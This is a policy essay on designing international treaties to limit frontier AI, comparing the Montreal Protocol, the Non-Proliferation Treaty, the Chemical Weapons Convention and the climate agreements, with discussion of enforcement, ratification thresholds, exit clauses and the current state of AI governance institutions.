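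Substitutes made all of this affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, said before the negotiations ended that it could develop them within a few years if regulation created a market. A firm with patents on the substitutes had much less reason to fight the ban. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

Outsiders could also check compliance with the CFC ban from a distance by sampling the air, a method that cannot detect an illegal AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

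Ozone was an easier case than frontier AI in other ways too. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reviews research that describes ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests were close together. The US government calculated that America would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, but it does not believe the same about slowing AI. Copying the protocol's wording would therefore achieve little unless negotiators can also reproduce some of its incentives.

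### What a penalty for outsiders does to the numbers

In Barrett's model of 20 identical states, each treaty member gives up 3.5 units, its restraint gives every state a benefit of 1 unit, and the treaty stops growing at four members. Suppose members also restrict trade, so that each outsider loses 0.25 units for every member. If *n* other states are in, a state gets *n* − 0.25*n* by staying out and *n* + 1 − 3.5 by joining.

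| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| 19 | 16.5 | 14.25 |

Joining becomes the better choice once more than ten others have joined. Each new member then increases the disadvantage of staying out, until all 20 have joined, each has a net payoff of 16.5, and nobody incurs the penalty for staying out.

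The calculation assumes that members keep restraining themselves when another state leaves. On that assumption, a treaty with ten or fewer members collapses because each member would do better outside it. In the original model, the remaining members abandon restraint once it no longer benefits them, and this threat keeps four states in the treaty. If members behave that way here, the treaty can get stuck at four, because a fifth member would get 1.5 inside and 3 outside.

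Negotiators can avoid both traps by having the duties take effect only once 12 states have ratified. No state then has to carry out the duties in a group that is too small, and each of the 12 is slightly better off staying than leaving. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, which required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

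The model leaves out what members lose by restricting trade and assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Either those losses or retaliation could remove the advantage of joining, which is only 0.25 at 12 members.

### Whether market access could play this role for AI

Members of an AI agreement could ban the sale in their countries of any model that had not passed the agreed tests. An AI company that didn't comply would lose its customers in those countries, so the size of the members' markets would matter more than the number of members. A group that included the EU, Japan, Britain and India would be hard for AI companies to ignore.

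How much such a penalty can achieve depends on what the treaty requires. If the penalty is still 0.25 but a state loses only 1.5 units through restraint, joining is worthwhile once more than two others have joined. If the state loses 6 units, more than 20 others would have to join, and there are only 19. A penalty can support light duties such as testing and incident reporting, but no market outside the United States and China is likely to be valuable enough to make up for giving up the next model.

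The exemption for non-members who meet the limits would be particularly useful for AI. Members could accept models from any developer that follows the rules, even if its government hasn't signed the agreement, so American companies could qualify without a Senate vote. The exemption would also make it harder for the US government to call the rule discriminatory, though it might still respond with tariffs.

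Sales restrictions do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research. CFC producers also had another product to sell. A company barred from training a more powerful model could still sell its existing ones and build specialised systems, but that is a poor substitute if a rival can keep training more powerful models.

### What states get for joining

Penalties alone tend to produce reluctant members. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members gave up nuclear weapons, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An equivalent AI agreement would offer computing time, trained staff and reliable access to good models to any state that applies the agreed rules.

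Sharing also has risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Countries that receive chips or model weights could likewise use them for other purposes, and nobody can take back copied weights. Access through the internet is safer for the supplier, who can end it after a breach. But recipients have already experienced a foreign government switching off a model, so they will want a promise that they will lose access only after a serious and proven violation.

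The timing of benefits also affects how much states trust an agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states gave up the option of building nuclear weapons at once, and they have complained for decades that the nuclear states never disarmed. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries received funding while they were still cutting their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement would be more convincing if, in its first year, it opened testing institutes, paid for computing power and published who had contributed.

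### Who decides, and what follows a breach

The IAEA is a good inspectorate, but it cannot penalise states itself. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses Iran to show that inspectors can establish a breach decades before the consequences arrive. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and that nuclear powers can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

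According to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, if members of an AI agreement could not halt one another's development, the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a state's reputation. That is a weak deterrent if the reward is a decisive technological lead.

Drafters can reduce the problem by making action the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so the accused state and a few allies can't block it. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because governments fear a demand in return. An AI agreement could also make penalties the default. If a developer missed the deadline for reporting an incident, its right to sell in members' markets would lapse after a set period unless a large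 majority voted to extend that right.

The body that runs the agreement would also need authority to update tests and thresholds and to order inspections. Governments will accept this more easily if the body's powers are narrow and developers can appeal its decisions. No voting rule will force the United States or China to shut down a project that it considers vital. For these two countries, the realistic aim is to expose cheating early and to attach consequences serious enough that honest reporting looks better.

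### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Main duty | Best case | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency (an "IAEA for AI") | States let a common body monitor their rules and inspect data centres | Trained inspectors would be ready for any later agreement | It can expose a powerful state but can't stop it |
| Chip agreement (an "NPT for AI") | Only states with approved safety rules may import advanced chips | Membership brings an immediate benefit | Chip exporters would control everyone else's access |
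| MIRI's draft agreement | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | It would stop dangerous development before a disaster | It concentrates power and gives up the benefits of better AI |
| Red lines | States never build or use AI for certain purposes | The rules are easy to understand and cost little | Breaches may be impossible to detect |
| Incident and testing agreements | Developers report serious incidents and test models | A few states could start now | They don't limit how powerful AI becomes |

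Belfield's International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. It would start with the existing network of government testing institutes and later add trial inspections of data centres. The Norwegian–Finnish Call for Control asks states to explore a looser version of such an institution.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the usual criticisms of comparing AI to nuclear technology. AI develops faster than institutions do, private companies play a bigger role than they did in nuclear technology, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created a shared view of the danger. The analogy is also weak on measurement. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium and know that about eight kilograms is enough for a bomb, but nobody can measure an AI system's dangerous abilities that way. These objections are mostly about what an agency could enforce.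 They don't count against building one for testing and inspection, as long as nobody expects it to restrain a great power by itself.

The chip agreement would add the incentive such an agency lacks. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The suppliers could therefore enforce the rule quite well. But China is building its own chips and might never join. Importers would also resent a treaty that ranked countries permanently, as many non-nuclear states resent the NPT. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power, and accepts that the case would be much weaker otherwise.

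MIRI's draft is the most complete proposal and by far the most demanding. The United States and China would lead its executive council, and other powerful states might join them. Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Members would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would otherwise make the chip limits useless. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but states could then disrupt a project by other means. People could keep using existing models, and specialised AI such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

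Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt could last decades and would hurt industry and financial markets, that inspections could leak secrets, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that the present course carries a greater authoritarian risk, because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is serious, but they don't explain what would restrain the two governments on the council once they could decide who may do research.

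The lost benefits are just as hard to weigh. Patients might wait many years for medicines that better AI would have helped to discover. That wait is easy to justify to someone who accepts a 10% chance of human extinction, but not to someone who thinks the chance is tiny or that a halt would only move the work to secret laboratories. The draft could also become obsolete. Scher and colleagues say that once models can substantially automate AI research, members would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them, which would require more invasive measures. They don't expect governments to sign the full text soon and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

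Red lines would be much easier to explain to the public. Governments could begin with the ban that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, on using AI to develop biological weapons. A clear prohibition can create a stigma even without inspectors, and it gives honest governments a reason to prosecute offenders at home. But without inspections, a government can sign a ban and secretly break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Red lines are therefore most useful where members can test for the forbidden ability or see the forbidden act. "No model that can copy itself to other computers without permission" would be a better start than "no loss of human control", because members could test for it.

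Incident and testing agreements require the least, and Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that a pure reporting system would change little. It would change more if reporting and testing became conditions of sale. A coalition of large markets could require both of every developer, let a technical body set the figures, and suspend sales by any company that refused. This would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, but it would give states experienced inspectors, a shared record of incidents and a tested penalty, which every stricter design in the table also needs.

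## Making an agreement last

A rule on frontier AI has to outlast the governments that accept it, the public's interest in the subject and the models its drafters had in mind. Governments have been trying to make lasting rules on climate change since 1992. Their first treaty required very little. They then tightened it, but lost the most important member and had to start again.

### From the 1992 convention to the Paris Agreement

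| Step | What governments gained | What they lost or put off | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | Nearly universal membership, national reports, regular conferences | Any binding limit on emissions | 15 months of talks, then nearly two years to enter into force |
| Berlin Mandate, 1995 | A decision to negotiate stronger commitments by a set date | New duties for developing countries | 3 years after the convention |
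| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts for rich countries | The United States; limits on China and India | Under 3 years of talks, then over 7 to enter into force |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Pledges from rich and poor countries alike | Legal force | 12 years after Kyoto |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Duties for every member | Any obligation to meet the targets | 6 years after Copenhagen, then 11 months to enter into force |

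Of these steps, the Berlin Mandate is perhaps the most useful model for AI. At their first conference, members of the convention agreed that rich countries' existing commitments were inadequate, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). They set up a working group to strengthen these commitments through "a protocol or another legal instrument" by the third conference, according to UNFCCC's *Revised text under negotiation*. The group met that deadline. No decision on frontier AI has yet combined a legal form, a negotiating body and a deadline.

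The mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, including China, a flaw that later kept the United States, the most important prospective member, out of Kyoto. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* shows that members of Congress were already worried about American competitiveness. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. A mandate for AI talks that exempted either American or Chinese developers would probably fail in the same way.

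In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to write a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but they reached the Copenhagen climate conference without an agreed text. A small group that included the United States, China and India wrote a short political accord in the final hours. Several countries objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. The accord nevertheless introduced the method that the Paris Agreement later used, in which each country writes its own target.

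Under the Paris Agreement, members must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the target. Barack Obama held that such an agreement did not need Senate approval, as the law professor Michael Gerrard explains in Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. This made it as easy for the next president to leave as it had been for the United States to join.

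All this work has only partly helped the climate. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, down from about 3.6°C in the group's 2015 projection. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of the improvement. The UN's environment agency now considers a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

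Governments may have far less time than this to bring an AI agreement into force. The Kyoto Protocol took longer to enter into force than ChatGPT has existed. If governments had adopted an AI treaty in October 2019 and it had taken as long, it would be entering into force about now, with rules written when GPT-2 was among the best language models.

In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) argues that governments should therefore start talks on a binding agreement before scientists agree on the risks, as they did for climate in Berlin, and have a draft ready. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since the rivalry over AI is more about national security and a few countries control most of the computing power. Climate policy was slow partly because it affects how almost everyone heats their home, travels and eats, whereas limits on frontier training would directly affect only a handful of companies.

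### A framework with protocols, or one detailed treaty

A framework convention lets governments leave the difficult duties to later protocols, which are separate treaties made under the convention. The wait for a protocol varies widely. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two years. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention got its first protocol, on smuggling, in 2012, and that protocol took effect only in 2018.

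A framework has another advantage in American law. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention without opposition, which later allowed lawyers to argue that the Paris Agreement only elaborated a treaty the United States had already joined. A modest AI convention could make it easier for a later president to accept stronger rules.

Governments that start with a framework agreement may never agree on the details. A single detailed treaty avoids this risk, but negotiators may need a decade to write one. Formal talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted from 1980 to 1992.

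The 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons combined the two approaches. It opened with three protocols, and a state had to accept at least two of them to join. In 1995 members added a ban on blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them, but they failed to agree on a ban on landmines. An AI convention could open with a protocol on incident reporting and set a date for a second protocol, on testing, much as the Berlin Mandate set a date for a climate protocol.

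### When the duties begin

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%. The other industrialised countries accounted for only 47%, so without the United States, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

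A similar rule for AI would be even more sensitive to individual states. If the United States has 75% of the relevant computing power and China has 15%, any threshold above 25% gives the United States a veto, and any threshold above 85% gives China one too. Such vetoes can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

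A treaty that requires few ratifications can take effect sooner, but it may bind only states that matter little to AI governance. The best solution is probably to set different ratification requirements for different duties. Incident reporting could begin after five ratifications, since five countries can usefully warn one another. Limits on training would begin only after both the United States and China had ratified, because neither would accept them without the other.

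States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

### Rules that experts can update

Amending a treaty usually means another round of ratification, so the parts that will need updating soonest belong in an annex with an easier procedure. Members of the Montreal Protocol use such a procedure to tighten limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its list of chemicals in an annex. A change recommended by the convention's executive council is approved unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. Members added the Novichok group of nerve agents in November 2019, 20 months after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

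Even 20 months is slow for AI, so an annex could automatically lower a computing threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms, unless members voted for another figure. At the rate of improvement cited in MIRI's draft treaty, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to about 3 × 10^24 after one year.

Governments may hesitate to give experts this much power. They can limit it by keeping the treaty's purpose, its penalties and the kinds of duty it imposes in the main text, and letting the experts change only figures, tests and definitions. No procedure is safe from political pressure, though. In 2025 the US government threatened countries and negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the International Maritime Organization postponed the plan.

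### Who does the work between meetings

Like the AI summits, the annual climate conferences change hosts. Their agenda has stayed much more consistent than the summits' because a permanent secretariat in Bonn prepares every meeting and collects national reports.

The secretariat is financially vulnerable. The United States normally provided about 22% of its core budget but has stopped paying. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the gap. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, depends on voluntary contributions. The United States has provided about 30% of these over the panel's history. In October 2025 the panel warned of an "accelerating decline" in donations.

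An AI secretariat could reduce this risk with fixed contributions, a limit on any one member's share and a reserve large enough to fund a year's work. Philanthropy would be a poor fallback, because many of the people rich enough to help made their money from the companies the secretariat would oversee.

A secretariat with a useful technical job can survive without a treaty in force. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

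### Exit clauses and their price

An exit clause can persuade a hesitant government to join an agreement, or to accept stricter duties, because the government can leave if the agreement goes wrong. The law professor Laurence Helfer made this argument in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) but also warned that members will invest less in an agreement their partners can easily abandon.

A country can give notice that it is leaving the Paris Agreement only three years after the agreement takes effect for that country, and the exit takes effect a year later. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, so the delay kept the absence to three and a half months.

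The second exit was faster because the three years had already passed, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives the date as 27 February 2027.

Senate approval has not protected the climate convention. The mainstream legal view, according to the former American climate negotiator Sue Biniaz, is that a president may leave a treaty without asking the Senate. Congress has passed a law to stop presidents from leaving NATO this way and could try the same for an AI treaty, although lawyers would dispute whether it was constitutional. Biniaz and Oona Hathaway of Yale think a future president could rejoin the climate convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote, but the Cambridge researcher Joanna Depledge thinks rejoining would need a new vote.

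A short notice period for withdrawal is dangerous if an AI agreement limits training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its exit in 2003 after building up a nuclear programme as a member. A state could similarly use shared chips and test methods, prepare a large training run and then leave. Inspections should therefore continue during the notice period, and a state that leaves should lose its access to shared computing power immediately. In an agreement on incident reporting, a few months' notice would do little harm and might attract more members.

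### The institutions that would have to carry an AI agreement

The UN Dialogue on AI Governance has only one more session in its mandate, in New York in May 2027. It has no permanent chair, and the first co-chairs' term has ended, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes. Unless governments renew the Dialogue's mandate in the review that starts in autumn 2027, the UN will have no regular meeting at which all its members discuss AI.

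The UN may also have no elected leader in January. The Security Council's tenth informal vote, on 30 November, again failed to produce a successor to António Guterres (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the support of 11 of the 15 members, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, who can veto a candidate. Diplomats are discussing a caretaker. The UN Charter does not provide for a deadlock (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026).

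The scientific panel and the Dialogue can survive this because they rest on a General Assembly resolution. Guterres's call for a framework on AI risks within a year is much more fragile, since no resolution supports it and a caretaker would have little authority to push it.

US withdrawals are a bigger threat to any institution that depends on American money or data. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, many of which the White House accused of promoting "global governance", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. In September the United States also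 gave notice that it would leave the Council's anti-corruption group, the Associated Press reported. The United States therefore looks very unlikely to ratify the Council's AI convention under this president. The January list does not include the OECD or the ITU, which both work on AI, but Trump's review of other organisations continues.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to advance international AI governance. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It has four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check on developers, and AI serves the public good. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new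 international standards before this month's G20 meeting in Miami.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects global AI rules. Even if both governments join, the agreement may be hard to sustain because the G20 has no permanent secretariat and Britain's presidency lasts one year. Britain could hand the standards to the network of government testing institutes and agree on a programme with South Korea, which is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2028. South Korea is a promising partner because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and co-chairs the next UN Dialogue.

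Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids rules that clash with other countries' rules. But if the G20 fails to agree, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law. Passing a law on incident reporting now would be safer, and Parliament could adjust the details later.

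### Would informal arrangements last longer?

Some international rules have lasted for decades without a treaty. Technical committees can revise standards without parliamentary approval, and governments can copy laws that work in other countries. A standard that everyone follows within a year may do more good than a treaty that takes seven years to enter into force.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a good example of lasting international cooperation. Central banks founded it in 1974, and its decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries adopted its 1988 standard on how much capital banks must hold. The committee has a permanent secretariat and has since rewritten its rules twice. Banks that follow the rules find it easier to do business abroad. But members are less reliable when a rule is expensive. The United States, for example, missed the January 2023 start date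 for the latest reforms.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is stricter. Its members review one another and publish a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that being on the list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The task force began in 1989 with a temporary mandate, which ministers kept extending until they made it permanent in 2019.

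Neither arrangement is legally binding, but both have staff, regular reviews and consequences for ignoring the rules, which most AI pledges lack. Within about two years of the Seoul summit, leading developers weakened their promises to pause, as competition made those promises harder to keep. AI laws are converging only loosely, and even California and New York set different deadlines for reporting an incident.

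Informal standards should work well for measuring what models can do and for formatting incident reports, because everyone gains from using the same method. They are much less suitable for a promise to stop training, because a developer can gain a great deal by quietly breaking it. Governments can start with informal standards and write them into law or a treaty once they have proved useful, as long as somebody is responsible for that second step.

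### Early signs of decay

The United States began to withdraw from the climate convention in practice long before its exit had legal effect. In March 2025, US officials missed a session of the IPCC for the first time since the panel was founded in 1988. That year the government also failed to report its emissions, stopped paying its contributions and sent no delegation to the annual climate conference. It gave formal notice only in February 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later.

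| Sign | What to check for AI |
|---|---|
| Missed reports | Whether governments and developers publish what they promised on time, and whether anyone asks for late reports |
| Lower-level delegations | Whether ministers and security officials come to Geneva in June 2027, or only junior diplomats |
| Unfunded bodies | Whether the UN's Global Fund for AI and the testing institutes have money for several years |
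| Softer wording | Whether "must" becomes "should", a date disappears, or a duty becomes something to "explore" |

One of these signs alone may mean little. A junior delegation can be appropriate for a routine technical meeting, and a small government may fail to submit a report because it lacks staff. Several signs from the same important member are more serious, and the secretariat should ask that government for an explanation before the government gives notice of withdrawal.

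Talks can also be well attended and still achieve little. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, reported that 197 nations were represented at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, which suggests that the process can survive without the United States. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reported in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the conference produced few meaningful commitments. National climate plans would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.
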